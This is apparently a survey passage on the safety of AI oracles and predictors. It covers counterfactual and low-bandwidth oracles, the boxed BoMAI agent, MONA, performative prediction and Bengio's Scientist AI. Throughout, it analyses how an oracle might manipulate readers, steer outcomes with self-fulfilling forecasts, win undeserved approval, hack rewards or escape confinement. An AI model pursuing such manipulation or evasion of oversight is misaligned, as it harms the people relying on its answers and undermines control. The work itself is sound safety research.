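*Thinking inside the box*, a 2012 paper by Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom, considered oracles because giving a superintelligent system good goals had proved harder than expected. It criticised various methods of controlling an oracle. Armstrong later concentrated on a problem that remains even if confinement never fails, which is that people read the oracle's answers and act on them.

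### Rewarding answers that nobody reads

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) assumes an oracle of unlimited intelligence confined in a perfect box. It also assumes that at least one of the oracle's possible answers would eventually lead to its release, and that release would bring the highest possible reward. An oracle that maximises reward would then give that answer to any question. Nobody knows whether such an answer exists for any real group of readers. Armstrong and O'Rourke assumed the worst because a design that is safe in the hardest case should also be safe in easier ones.

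Switching the oracle off before anyone reads its answer would remove the incentive to manipulate, but also the incentive to be right. Their *counterfactual oracle* gets round this by scoring a small, random share of its answers, which nobody ever reads. An automatic system records each of these answers, waits to see what happens in the world and rewards the oracle for accuracy. In every other case the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down, and only then do people read what it wrote. The reward is

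*R* = *I* × *S*

where *I* is 1 if the answer stays unread and 0 otherwise, and *S* is the score for accuracy.

Suppose an answer stays unread with probability 0.01. An honest answer has an accuracy of 0.9 whether or not anyone reads it. A manipulative answer has an accuracy of 0.6 if nobody reads it, but if people do read it, they act in a way that makes it completely accurate.

| | Honest answer | Manipulative answer |
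|---|---|---|
| Accuracy if unread | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Accuracy if read | 0.9 | 1 |
| Expected reward if every answer counts | 0.9 | 0.996 |
| Expected reward if only unread answers count | 0.009 | 0.006 |

If every answer counts, manipulation earns 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0.6 = 0.996, which is more than honesty earns. If only unread answers count, honesty earns more, at 0.01 × 0.9 compared with 0.01 × 0.6 for manipulation. The oracle knows the same amount about its readers in both cases. If it became better at predicting them, its rewards for unread answers would not change.

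The margin is small, however. Suppose a manipulative answer, once read, still has a probability *e* of earning the oracle a reward of 1. The expected reward for that answer rises to 0.006 + 0.99*e*, which is more than 0.009 once *e* exceeds about 0.3%. If half of all answers stayed unread, *e* would have to exceed 30%, but users would lose half their answers. The design therefore depends on protecting the reward as well as defining it. Armstrong and O'Rourke assume that the oracle can't manipulate the automatic scoring system and that shutting it down ends any chance of reward.

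*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) reaches the same conclusion about incentives using a diagram whose arrows show what affects what. The actual world has no effect on the counterfactual oracle's reward, so the oracle has no incentive to influence that world. In a variant from *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021), the oracle plans its answer for an imagined world where nobody will read it, so no answer actually has to go unread. This variant suits a system whose designers write the planning step themselves, but a system that learns its behaviour from rewards would still need some answers to actually go unread so that it could learn from them.

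The score *S* also has to reward the right answer. For numerical questions, Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest penalising the square of the error. If a company's profit is equally likely to be 4 or 8, predicting 6 has an expected penalty of 4, while predicting either 4 or 8 has an expected penalty of 8. The oracle does best by giving the average it expects in a world where nobody has read its answer.

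One test of the idea used a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody read the predictions, the first company made 25, the second 24, and so on down to 0. If investors and consumers read a prediction, the company made 70% of that amount plus 60% of the predicted profit. For example, a company that would otherwise have made 6 made 7.8 if they read a prediction of 6.

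The network learned only from unread predictions, and its error on those fell to zero, but its published predictions remained wrong. Even if it knew exactly the profits that follow unread predictions, its published predictions would have an average squared error of about 19. The experiment illustrates this loss of accuracy but provides little evidence about manipulation, since such a simple network could not have planned to influence anyone.

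### Questions that the counterfactual oracle can't answer well

People sometimes want a forecast of what would happen if they never saw it. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* gives the example of future risks, which people ask about in order to prevent them, so they need to know what would happen without the warning. But *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) observes that people usually consult an oracle because they want its answer to influence them. In those cases, a forecast that assumes nobody reads it may describe the wrong situation.

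The automatic system must also be able to measure whether an answer was right. Asking whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if doctors test the treatment when the answer stays unread. This makes it hard to ask for an explanation, or for a plan that nobody would try without the oracle's advice.

Users also cannot respond to an unread answer by asking a second oracle the same question. The first oracle might anticipate this and predict a world in which people have read the second oracle's answer. Its forecast would then no longer describe a world without advice.

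### A short list of permitted answers

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the *low-bandwidth oracle*, restricts what the oracle can output. In the simplest version, it can only answer yes or no. More generally, it can only choose from a list of answers that the designers have good reason to think are safe.

People read every answer, and the reward can depend on what happens afterwards. For instance, the oracle might have to pick the company whose shares will perform best over the next week. If its choice ranks *r*th out of *n* companies, its reward is (*n* − *r*)/(*n* − 1). With 26 companies, the best choice earns 1, the sixth best earns 0.8 and the worst earns 0.

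A low-bandwidth oracle's objective depends on events outside the oracle, so it has a reason to influence them. Its designers try to prevent this by restricting it to a list of answers they consider safe, so that even if it has a reason to misuse an answer, it lacks a suitable one. A counterfactual oracle can give long answers because it has no reason to misuse them. Greater capability is more of a problem for the low-bandwidth design, because a more capable oracle might find a harmful use for an answer on the list.

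An oracle restricted to a short list of answers can still handle questions with no automatic test of correctness. If it recommends one research project from a list, its users can fund that project and a randomly chosen one, then reward the oracle according to how much better its choice turned out. That judgement can be entirely subjective. The design works worst when choosing an answer makes that answer come true, as a share tip might by raising the share's price.

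The low-bandwidth oracle also needs a myopic objective, one that counts only the reward for the current question. If it counted rewards from many questions, it could benefit from a series of answers that are each harmless but harmful in combination. Using two oracles can create the same problem. Designers who have checked all 32 possible 5-bit messages, but need one of 1,024 possible answers, could ask one oracle for the first 5 bits and another for the last 5. They would then be relying on 1,024 pairs of messages that they haven't checked.

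If the users can check and reward the first half before asking for the second, each oracle's reward depends only on its own half. But if they can judge only the complete answer, both oracles could gain from a harmful combination.

### An agent in a sealed room

Armstrong and O'Rourke assume the oracle already knows how its reward works. In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2020), Michael Cohen, Badri Vellambi and Marcus Hutter designed an agent that has to learn this. The agent, BoMAI ("Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence"), is a variant of AIXI that runs on a computer in a sealed room.

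A human operator sits in the room with the computer. At each step the agent prints a short text, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. No information can leave while the door is closed. Pressing the door button ends the episode before the door opens, and the agent receives zero reward for all the remaining steps. An operator must start the next episode.

The agent maximises its reward within the current episode. Its actions can affect the outside world only after the door opens, and by then the operator has given all the rewards for that episode. Suppose the agent expects a reward of 0.7 at each of the next 20 steps. If the door opens now, it loses 14 points of expected reward, and nothing that happens outside can make up for this. The agent therefore has no reason to seek power outside, even if it would be very good at getting it.

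The agent may still have reasons to seek influence inside the room, including over the operator. The argument depends on both the box and the myopic objective. An agent that counted rewards from later episodes could benefit from changing the outside world between episodes. If information could leave the room, even an agent that cared only about the current episode might benefit from acting outside before the episode ended.

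To learn how to earn rewards, the agent sometimes lets a human mentor choose its actions for a whole episode. The probability that it does this is proportional to how much it expects to learn, capped at 1. Because its initial uncertainty is finite, it can learn only a finite amount, so the probability of asking the mentor falls towards zero.

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter prove that the agent's expected reward per episode will be at least as high as the mentor's would be, apart from a gap that shrinks to zero over time. The proof assumes that the agent considers the true environment and the mentor's actual policy among its possibilities. They also expect the agent to do far better than people, because it would learn everything its observations could teach it. Given enough data about cancer, for example, it might suggest groundbreaking research even if the mentor knew little about the disease.

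### Learning that the outside world doesn't matter

The agent acts on its model of the world, which might be wrong. For example, the model might treat the reward as whatever number the computer has stored, instead of the number the operator gave. Both versions fit past experience equally well if nobody has ever changed a stored number. But if the agent's model equates the reward with the stored number, events after the door opens could still affect the reward under that model, so the agent would have a reason to care about the outside world.

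Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter therefore make the agent favour models that use little memory during an episode. Because the room is sealed, an accurate model can treat the outside world as frozen until the door opens, then compute what happened there between episodes, when memory use carries no penalty. A model that connects outside events to the current episode's rewards has to track those events during the episode, which uses memory.

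If a model needs *ℓ* cells of memory during an episode, the agent multiplies the model's initial weight by *β*^*ℓ*, where *β* is between 0 and 1. When *β* is 0.5, each extra cell halves the weight, as each extra bit of program does in AIXI. When *β* is 0.1, ten extra cells divide the weight by ten billion.

They call a model *benign* if the rewards it predicts don't depend on outside events that the agent caused during the same episode. Their safety theorem is that the probability of the agent eventually using only benign models approaches 1 as *β* approaches zero. An agent that plans with a benign model has no incentive to gain power outside the room.

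The theorem assumes that every sufficiently accurate model that isn't benign needs more memory during an episode than the true model does. This is plausible, since modelling the room and the outside world should take more memory than modelling the room alone, but it is unproven. The theorem also requires that information can't leave the room in time to affect the reward. If it could, the true model would not be benign.

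Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, looked for evidence in ten simulated control tasks. For each task, they took the smallest neural network that beat the median entry on a public leaderboard. The widest layer of these networks had between 8 and 24 units in the three tasks with two to four state variables, and 400 and 1,600 units in the two tasks with 24 variables.

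The researchers call this evidence preliminary. It compares networks for different tasks, while the assumption is about two models of the same observations. The researchers suggest next testing whether a model needs more memory when one environment completely contains another.

The safety theorem also gives no date by which the agent will be safe. Cohen and his co-authors offer only an informal argument about the period before then. They expect the agent to learn early that opening the door ends its reward, long before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there. A stronger memory penalty also lowers the initial weight of the true model, which weakens the proven limit on how often the agent needs its mentor.

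Like AIXI, the agent is far too demanding to build as described, but it is still a strong counterexample to the claim that a very capable reward-maximiser must seek power over the world. The theorem relies on an objective that ends with the episode, a box that makes the outside world irrelevant until then, and a way of learning that leads the agent to believe the outside world is irrelevant during the episode.

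### Convincing answers and correct ones

Confining the agent to a sealed room doesn't ensure that its answers are true. When asked to solve a problem, the agent has an incentive to give a convincing solution. It has a reason to give a correct one only to the extent that the operator can recognise it as correct. Cohen and his co-authors don't consider such deception dangerous in itself, because people can find the mistake and try again. For example, a team could ask for a proposal in one episode and for the best argument that it will fail in the next.

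This approach works if people discover a bad answer before it does serious harm. The agent is indifferent to the outside world, so it has no reason to help them. It might recommend a plan that impresses the operator but later causes an accident the agent did not intend. The researchers also ask whether the agent could gain by threatening harm outside. They think it would be difficult to make a credible threat, since the operator could prevent any harm by leaving the room and doing nothing.

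Cohen and colleagues describe a variant that tries to inform the operator rather than impress them. At the end of each episode, the operator gives a probability that some event will happen, and the agent's score depends on how accurate that probability is. If the event happens, the score is the logarithm of the probability, so raising it from 50% to 80% improves the score from −0.69 to −0.22.

The agent also needs to model events as turning out independently of its own actions, so that it won't expect to gain by making its predictions come true. Even then, the researchers say, without the box it would have an incentive to gain power and replace the operator with someone better at prediction. This objective sounds honest but depends on something outside the agent, like the standard for explanations that Yudkowsky criticised.

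### When training produces a different objective

BoMAI is defined to maximise the current episode's reward. A neural network trained on the same reward might not pursue it, as Levine noted of trained systems in general. Ending the episode would then stop the reward but leave the network with an incentive to affect what happens next, and the sealed room would again be an obstacle to its objective.

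*MONA* (2025), short for "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval", applies a myopic objective to systems that learn from rewards. The agent learns from each action's immediate reward plus an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. Later rewards don't count towards that action.

Suppose one action leads to 10 points later by a route the overseer doesn't understand, while another looks useful to the overseer and gets 3 points of approval. Neither action gets any immediate reward. Ordinary training over the whole task could favour the first action because of the later points. Under MONA's objective, the first action scores 0 and the second scores 3. The agent can therefore learn to take steps that serve a long-term purpose, but the overseer provides the foresight.

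MONA is meant to prevent *reward hacking* (scoring well in ways the developers didn't intend) that takes several steps. Its designers accept that an agent may still find a single action that wins undeserved approval, but they consider this easier to deal with. BoMAI has a similar weakness, since its answers need only convince the operator. MONA can also lose some of the benefit of a very capable agent, because an overseer who can't judge the agent's proposals may reject good ones.

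Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, criticise the usual approach to oracles, in which designers try to contain a superintelligence that already exists. They propose training the boxed system so that it is unlikely to develop preferences at all, a design they call Scientist AI. They argue that a model trained on human writing may learn to imitate human drives, and that rewarding it for answers that please evaluators gives it a further push towards influencing people.

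That objection applies to a network trained with BoMAI's reward more than to BoMAI itself. If the network learned to care about people's approval in general, it might want approval from people other than the operator in the room. The proofs and incentive diagrams take the system's objective as given, so they can't establish how often this would happen.

### Harm from honest answers

Bengio and colleagues' safety argument does not cover honest mistakes or human misuse. Confining an AI in a box has the same limitation if people can carry useful answers out. In *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026), the problem arises even when the oracle has no goals of its own and makes no mistakes.

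In one model, a defender and an attacker play a game in which one side's gain is the other's loss. The AI can calculate strategies that the players can't, but it doesn't know which of them is asking, so both can read its advice. The attacker can work out everything the defender can. Under these conditions, if the advice always lets the defender find the strategy with the best guaranteed result for her, it also always lets the attacker find his. This theorem covers almost all games of this kind, except those with certain exact ties.

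Roughly, once the attacker knows the defender's best strategy, he can see which attacks do equally well against it. He then only has to solve a set of linear equations to find the right mixture of those attacks. Finding the mixture without knowing the defender's best strategy can be much harder.

In one example, a defender divides guards of different strengths between two sites, L and R. The attacker chooses one site and attacks with half the guards' total strength. The stronger side wins 1 and the other loses 1. A fair coin settles a tie at L, and the defender wins a tie at R. The defender can split guards of strengths 3, 5 and 8 evenly, with 8 at one site and 3 and 5 at the other, but can't split guards of strengths 3, 5 and 10 evenly. For a long list of guards, the attacker may be unable to work out whether an even split exists.

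If the attacker wrongly assumes that the defender can't split her guards evenly, he attacks each site half the time. A defender who always splits them evenly then wins 1/2 on average. Once the attacker learns from public advice about the best defence that an even split is possible, he switches to attacking L two-thirds of the time, and no defence can average more than 1/3.

A defender who follows the advice still gets at least 1/3 whatever the attacker does, so she is no worse off than she would be against a perfect opponent. But the advice removes the attacker's mistakes, which she could have exploited. The theorem covers only advice that is fully helpful in every game. An oracle that sometimes withholds information might avoid the conflict, and Mattsson and colleagues prove that in some games partial information can help the defender as much as possible without helping the attacker.

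Advice can do this damage only if the AI is better at the calculation than the attacker. As with Karnofsky's tool, the danger grows with capability and can exist even if the AI has no objective over the external world. An oracle could reduce the danger by working out who is asking and what they will do with the answer, but it would then be choosing its answers for their effects.

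## Predictors whose answers change what they predict

Forecasting looks like an ideal job for a tool when the forecast can't affect the outcome, as with an eclipse. The forecaster gives a probability, anyone can later compare it with what happened, and the only way to score well is to be right. A forecast of a share price, however, can move the price, because investors read it and trade.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction *performative* if it influences the outcome it aims to predict. They point out that such effects were familiar in the study of policy but neglected in machine learning. Developers noticed that their data changed after they deployed a model, and retrained the model in response.

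A system that only makes forecasts can therefore improve its score either by predicting more accurately or by changing the world so that it is easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a review also titled *Performative Prediction*, call these mechanisms learning and steering.

### The forecast with the best score

Suppose a newspaper publishes a forecast *p* of the probability that petrol will run short in its town. The higher the forecast, the more drivers rush to fill their tanks, so the probability of a shortage becomes

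*q* = 0.2 + 0.5*p*

Only a forecast of 40% is still correct after people have read it. If the paper prints that number, the probability is 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4.

Suppose an AI system writes the forecast, and its objective is to minimise the squared error. The error is (1 − *p*)² if there is a shortage and *p*² if there isn't. On average, the error is *q*(1 − *q*), which measures how uncertain the event is, plus (*p* − *q*)², which measures how far the forecast is from the true probability.

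| Forecast *p* | Resulting probability *q* | Error from uncertainty | Error from misreporting | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.24 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.30 |

The total always equals 0.2 + 0.1*p, so forecasting 0 gives the best score. The system can predict that the true probability will then be 20%, but it gains more from making the shortage less likely than it loses by misreporting. Choosing this forecast requires predicting how drivers will respond. A less capable system that ignored its own influence would report its actual estimate.

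*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) shows that the problem extends beyond squared error. A scoring rule is *strictly proper* if a forecaster always expects the best score from reporting exactly what it believes, provided the report doesn't affect the outcome. Here, a forecast is honest if it matches what the forecaster believes will happen once the forecast is out. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every strictly proper rule rewards a dishonest forecast under some patterns of influence, even when only one honest forecast exists and people's reactions dampen its effect.

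Such patterns are also common. If a smooth pattern is chosen at random, then under mild conditions a forecast that gives every outcome some chance is almost never both honest and best-scoring. In 948 simulated cases with five possible outcomes, the best-scoring forecast differed from the resulting probabilities by an average of 0.10, measured as the square root of the summed squared differences. The simulations used toy models in which the forecast's influence was linear, as in the petrol example.

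### Honest forecasts that cause bank runs

An honest predictor may still have to choose between several forecasts. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a newspaper whose AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers consider the forecast when deciding whether to withdraw their money. In their formula, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are all honest, because each would be correct if the newspaper published it.

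Under squared error, the best forecast in this example is 100%, which is not one of the three. It makes a run about 95% likely and has an expected error of 0.054, compared with 0.09 for the honest forecast of 10%. By giving it, the AI would almost certainly ruin the bank, although its objective contains nothing about banks. In the petrol example, the same objective led to a forecast that made a shortage less likely.

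Checking a forecaster's record would not reveal all such steering. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows how to find predictors that shape events but make predictions that no efficient test can tell apart from the true outcomes. If a newspaper printed a 90% chance of a run for many banks like this one, about nine in ten of them would have runs. Its record would look excellent, but most of those runs would not have happened if it had printed 10%.

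When there are two possible outcomes, a special scoring rule can make the forecast that scores best as close to honest as the designers like, provided they know a limit on how strongly the forecast influences events. But the rule has to reward accuracy far more at some probabilities than at others, so a model trained on it might predict well near two-thirds and badly near one-half. If several forecasts are honest, the rule still favours either the highest or the lowest. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that no proper scoring rule can guarantee arbitrarily small errors when there are three or more outcomes.

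Another remedy is to make predictors compete. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) considers a decision-maker who asks what would happen under each available action and then picks one. Earlier work had proved that such predictions cannot always lead the decision-maker to the best action. *Joint Scoring Rules* shows that zero-sum competition between several predictors, where one predictor's gain is another's loss, can overcome this limitation.

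The petrol example shows why competition helps. Suppose two systems make forecasts, the paper prints the average, and each system's score is its rival's error minus its own. If one forecasts 0 and the other forecasts 0.4, the paper prints 0.2 and the probability becomes 0.3. Both systems face the same uncertainty, so the error it causes cancels out of their scores. The remaining error is the squared gap between the forecast and the probability, which is 0.09 for the first system and 0.01 for the second, so the second scores higher. In this example, 0.4 is the best forecast whatever the rival forecasts, because making the shortage easier to predict helps both systems equally.

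### Learning without steering

A forecaster can also avoid steering if its training treats its influence as fixed. Suppose the paper first prints a forecast of 0, and shortages then occur 20% of the time. If training takes that rate as given, the best forecast is 0.2. Once the paper prints 0.2, the rate rises to 30%, so the next forecast is 0.3, followed by 0.35 and 0.375. Each round halves the remaining distance to the honest forecast of 0.4.

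Perdomo and colleagues call a prediction *performatively stable* if it is the best response to the outcomes it produces. They give conditions under which repeated retraining leads to a stable prediction with nearly the lowest possible error. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) extends the result to any algorithm that learns as data arrive and whose average excess error over the best single model in hindsight shrinks to zero.

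In the setting that Oesterheld and colleagues studied, every stable forecast is honest. A system trained this way doesn't choose among honest forecasts based on their effects. In the bank example, the objective neither favours nor prevents a run. Retraining that starts from a forecast of 50% ends at 10%, while retraining that starts from 70% ends at 90%.

The retrained forecaster and the one that predicts 0 can have the same data and skill, but they differ in whether their objective counts the effect of the forecast on the event. When people react to a forecast, squared error is partly an objective over the world as well as over outputs. The counterfactual oracle avoids this because it is scored only on answers that nobody reads, whereas retraining can use forecasts that everyone has read.

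Scoring a long series of forecasts together would bring back the incentive to influence outcomes. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and co-authors warn that an AI maximising the long-term accuracy of its predictions might try to make the world more predictable, much as the ideal prediction-seeking agent did with its own display. They add that even a purely predictive AI might in effect be able to choose among several self-fulfilling prophecies.

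### Predicting agents

Language models raise a further problem because they learn to predict text, and people write most text for a purpose. If a model accurately continues a swindler's letter, the continuation will be persuasive and false. A reader who acts on it loses money even if the model has no wish to cheat anyone. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger et al., 2023) discusses the risks of using models that predict agents.

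If a model answers by predicting what some author would write, the answer depends on that author's aims as well as the facts. This problem arises even when people use the model only to answer questions. Better prediction makes the problem worse, since a more capable model imitates a clever swindler more convincingly.

Bengio and colleagues propose a design, Scientist AI, that is meant to predict an agent's behavior without being an agent itself. For example, it should predict what a swindler would write in a letter, and judge whether the letter is true, without adopting the swindler's aims. It has a trained *Predictor*, which gives probabilities, and surrounding code, which determines how they are used.

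### Turning claims into evidence

Scientist AI works with statements that are either true or false, such as "It rains in Montreal on January 1st, 2030". "Red is the best colour" doesn't qualify, but "Yoshua prefers red to other colours" does. Before training, a process called *contextualisation* rewrites all the source material as such statements and marks each as a fact or an act of communication.

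Direct measurements, the results of computations and proven statements count as facts. By default, almost everything else is recorded as something someone said, with the source and date. For example, the dataset would contain the fact that the Flat Earth Society claimed on its website in 2025 that the Earth constantly accelerates upward, but not the claim itself as a fact.

The Predictor must also estimate whether the claim itself is true. A second trained component, the *Explainer*, proposes unobserved statements that might explain each record. For a record of someone claiming X, the proposed statements must include "X is true". The Predictor gives each proposed statement a probability, and the system can average over several sets of proposals to improve its answer.

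Suppose ten websites say that a herbal remedy works. A model trained to imitate them would say so too. Scientist AI would compare explanations, one of which is that the remedy works and another that the websites copied one another. If the remedy had a 10% chance of working before anyone saw the websites, and the ten claims were 50% likely if it works and 30% likely if it doesn't, the probability that it works is now

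(0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.3) ≈ 16%

This figure is the *Bayesian posterior*, the probability that follows from combining an initial probability with the evidence. The Predictor is trained to output the posterior for every question it might receive, given its whole dataset. Bengio and colleagues suggest initial probabilities that favour causal models with shorter descriptions. They call the posterior honest because it depends only on these initial probabilities and the data, although it may be wrong if either is poor.

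They set out requirements for a contextualisation algorithm but don't provide a finished one. The Predictor would also have to start from scratch, without the weights of an existing language model. But they suggest that fine-tuning an existing model on contextualised data could provide evidence about whether the approach is safer and more accurate.

### Training that ignores consequences

The other central requirement is *consequence-invariant training*, in which the effects of a deployed answer never influence which model is selected. Training can't reward the Predictor for those effects, and developers can't choose between its saved versions by how well each one did in use. They may add later events to the dataset for a future training run, but only as ordinary records.

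The Predictor can still learn to predict consequences. In the petrol example, it could work out that printing 0 would lead to a 20% chance of a shortage. Training would correct this estimate if it differed from the posterior, but would not reward the Predictor for preventing a shortage.

Bengio and colleagues also define the requirement mathematically. They consider ways of relabelling possible futures without changing the past or the initial probabilities, such as swapping heads and tails for all future tosses of a fair coin. Consequence-invariant training treats a predictor and its relabelled version alike, so it cannot favour one of two futures that differ only in their labels.

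In one example, a counter moves one step left or right at a time. The probability of a step to the right equals the published forecast, as long as the forecast is between 25% and 75%, so every forecast in that range is correct. A predictor could therefore steer the counter towards position 5 and still be perfectly accurate, by forecasting 75% whenever the counter is to the left of 5 and 25% whenever it is to the right.

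Left and right are interchangeable in this world, so an invariant predictor has to treat them as mirror images. If it forecasts a 75% chance of a step to the right at position 3, it must forecast a 75% chance of a step to the left at position −3. Steering to 5 requires steps to the right from both positions, so an invariant predictor cannot do it.

But an invariant predictor could still steer the counter to 0, because the mirror image of 0 is 0. Bengio and colleagues point out this gap and say the protection depends on how many suitable symmetries the world has, which they don't analyse. They apply the invariance requirement to the training process rather than to every partly trained predictor, since a partly trained predictor's mistakes will be lopsided.

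### Code that makes the choices

In Scientist AI, the surrounding code, or *scaffold*, chooses which forecasts to release and must follow explicit criteria that people can audit. For the petrol forecast, it would query the Predictor for the probability of a shortage under each value of *p* that the newspaper could print. The Predictor would return 0.2 for a forecast of 0 and 0.4 for a forecast of 0.4. The scaffold would release the forecast of 0.4 because it matches the probability the Predictor returned.

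For the bank, three forecasts match, and the scaffold could be set to release the one with the lowest predicted harm, the 10% forecast. If no forecast matches, the scaffold can release one that comes as close as possible. Bengio and colleagues give this answer to the objection about self-fulfilling forecasts.

When the scaffold prints 10% to avoid a bank run, it chooses that answer for its effects. The whole system is therefore an agent as defined earlier, even if the Predictor inside it is a tool. The system still steers, but the design puts its aim in code that people can read and change.

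The scaffold also includes a *guardrail*, which uses the Predictor to compare the probability of a specified harm with and without the answer being released. It withholds the answer if the difference is too large. The guardrail measures the difference in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability that something happens to the probability that it doesn't. An answer that raises the chance of harm from 1% to 2% raises the log-odds by about 0.7, so a guardrail with a threshold of 0.5 would block it.

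Checking answers one at a time can miss a gradual build-up of risk. If each of 100 answers adds 0.1 to the log-odds of harm and the increases accumulate, every answer passes, but together they multiply the odds of harm by about 22,000. Bengio and colleagues therefore must also assume that a guardrail based on the exact posterior would keep the total risk acceptable over the whole deployment. They say people must check or assume this for each use.

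### A bound on dangerous predictors

No real training run reaches the posterior exactly, so Bengio and colleagues ask how likely training is to produce a dangerous approximation. They count a predictor as dangerous if deploying it behind its guardrail would raise the log-odds of the specified harm by more than a set limit, compared with never answering. Their theorem is

P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ *C*_bad × *R*_shell

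The theorem sorts predictors into narrow bands by *loss*, the overall measure of how far their answers are from the posterior. *R*_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the predictors are random. *C*_bad is the largest factor by which training can increase the share of dangerous predictors within a band.

Suppose at most one in a million predictors in any band is dangerous before training. If training can make dangerous predictors at most 10 times as common within a band, the probability of getting one is at most 10 in a million, or one in 100,000. If it can make them 100,000 times as common, the bound rises to 10%. A factor of a million or more would make the bound useless, since every probability is at most 100%.

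The proof is short. After training, no band has a share of dangerous predictors above *C*_bad × *R*_shell, so the average across all bands can't exceed it either. Training may move predictors from high-loss bands to low-loss ones without affecting the bound. The theorem does not show that either factor is small, and Bengio and colleagues argue less formally that both are.

### Reasons to expect small numbers

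They argue that *R*_shell is small because serious harm usually requires many mistakes that fit together. In one example, the Predictor serves as a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot, and the specified harm is severe damage to many users who were initially healthy. Harming 100 users, with 100 critical messages each, would require the guardrail to wrongly approve 10,000 messages. If the mistakes were independent and each had a 1% chance, the chance of making all of them would be 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000.

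However, the mistakes might have a common cause. A predictor that underestimated every risk from chatbots could make all 10,000 at once. If one in 1,000 predictors in some band had this flaw and it made them dangerous, *R*_shell would be at least 0.1%, regardless of the number of messages. The theorem doesn't assume independence, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that dangerous predictors could be much more common if the relevant errors barely affect the loss.

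The argument that *C*_bad is small relies on consequence-invariant training. Since no training signal depends on harm, training could favour dangerous predictors within a band only if danger happened to correlate with some feature that does affect training. Bengio and colleagues propose comparing predictors with similar losses to see whether such features, including the gradients that guide training, help identify the dangerous ones.

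Neither factor can be calculated directly in practice. Finding many dangerous predictors in one band would refute the claim that *R*_shell is small, but finding none would not prove it. The low-loss bands where a useful Predictor should end up are also hard to sample, because random networks are very unlikely to forecast accurately.

Bengio and colleagues' arguments about accuracy also rest on two unproven assumptions. The first is that, given enough data, the best explanations of what people say will usually involve facts about the world. The second is that the Predictor will understand factual statements as intended, even in subjects where nearly all the training data consists of claims. Both are plausible but need testing in a working system.

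A simpler result does not require *C*_bad to be small. If the Predictor approaches the posterior as computing power increases, and a guardrail based on the exact posterior would be safe, the deployed system becomes safe in the limit. This does not show that the system is safe at any particular stage of training.

### Hidden goals and hidden knowledge

Critics of tool AI often worry that a network may develop an *inner optimiser*, a part that pursues a goal that training never rewarded. Bengio and colleagues reply that this cannot happen at the exact minimum of the loss, because the Predictor's answers there match the posterior. Before training reaches that minimum, an inner optimiser could cause harm only through the same coordinated errors as any other fault. A predictor containing one would therefore already be among the dangerous predictors counted in the bound.

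That reply is correct about the bound, but it leaves open how often training produces inner optimisers. If networks that plan towards goals also tend to predict better, training would favour them for their accuracy. If their goals also made them understate certain risks, the share of dangerous predictors could grow, even among predictors with equal loss. *C*_bad could then be large even if training never rewarded harmful consequences. Much the same doubt applies to whether hard training for capability can leave a system without goals.

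A related difficulty is *eliciting latent knowledge*, which means getting a model to report what it internally represents as true. A model might represent a plan as dangerous but report it as safe. In Scientist AI, the Explainer must put its reasons into words, and the Predictor must give each one a probability that affects the final answer. A plausible reason that doesn't support the conclusion makes these probabilities inconsistent, and training penalises the inconsistency.

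Bengio and colleagues accept that this solves only part of the problem. The Predictor could contain knowledge that never appears as a sentence, and an inner optimiser could use that knowledge to distort answers about safety while giving coherent explanations. Their bound covers this case too, but only if such distortions are as rare as they argue.

### An oracle as an agent that acts by writing

Genewein and colleagues argue that an oracle is an agent whose actions are pieces of text if it interacts with a world that persists from one answer to the next. It has less control over the world than a robot, but each answer can still change what happens next. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* similarly concedes that an oracle may count as an agent that acts through its users.

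That definition is so broad that even a calculator would be an agent, so Genewein and colleagues' claim about incentives matters more. They say that an oracle whose only goal is to minimise its future prediction errors has an implicit incentive to control the world and to manipulate users into asking questions with more predictable answers.

The mathematics oracle would have had a similar incentive to favor easy questions if it had added up its scores over many problems, because its objective would then have counted results on future questions. Consequence-invariant training doesn't count future results. It compares the Predictor's answers with a posterior based on a fixed dataset, so this argument does not seem to apply to Scientist AI if its training works as intended. A system can act on a persistent world through text even if training did not select the text for its effects there.

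Keeping such a system free of these incentives would also constrain its developers. Suppose a company trains ten versions of a Predictor, releases them all and keeps the one whose forecasts prove most accurate. Although no training run rewarded steering, the company may end up with the version whose forecasts make events most predictable. Keeping the version that users like best could also favour flattery. The requirement on training forbids both kinds of selection, although a company might regard either as ordinary product testing.

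Genewein and colleagues accept that a system could in principle be superhumanly capable without being agentic. But they expect economic and practical pressure to push developers towards autonomy, because human oversight is slow and expensive, and they think the most influential systems will probably be autonomous agents. Scientist AI partly allows for this, since its scaffold could use the Predictor to check the actions of a separate, untrusted agent. But the safety theorem covers only the Predictor, and Bengio and colleagues leave the safety of agents built around it to future work.

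## Experiments that separate a model's goals from its capability

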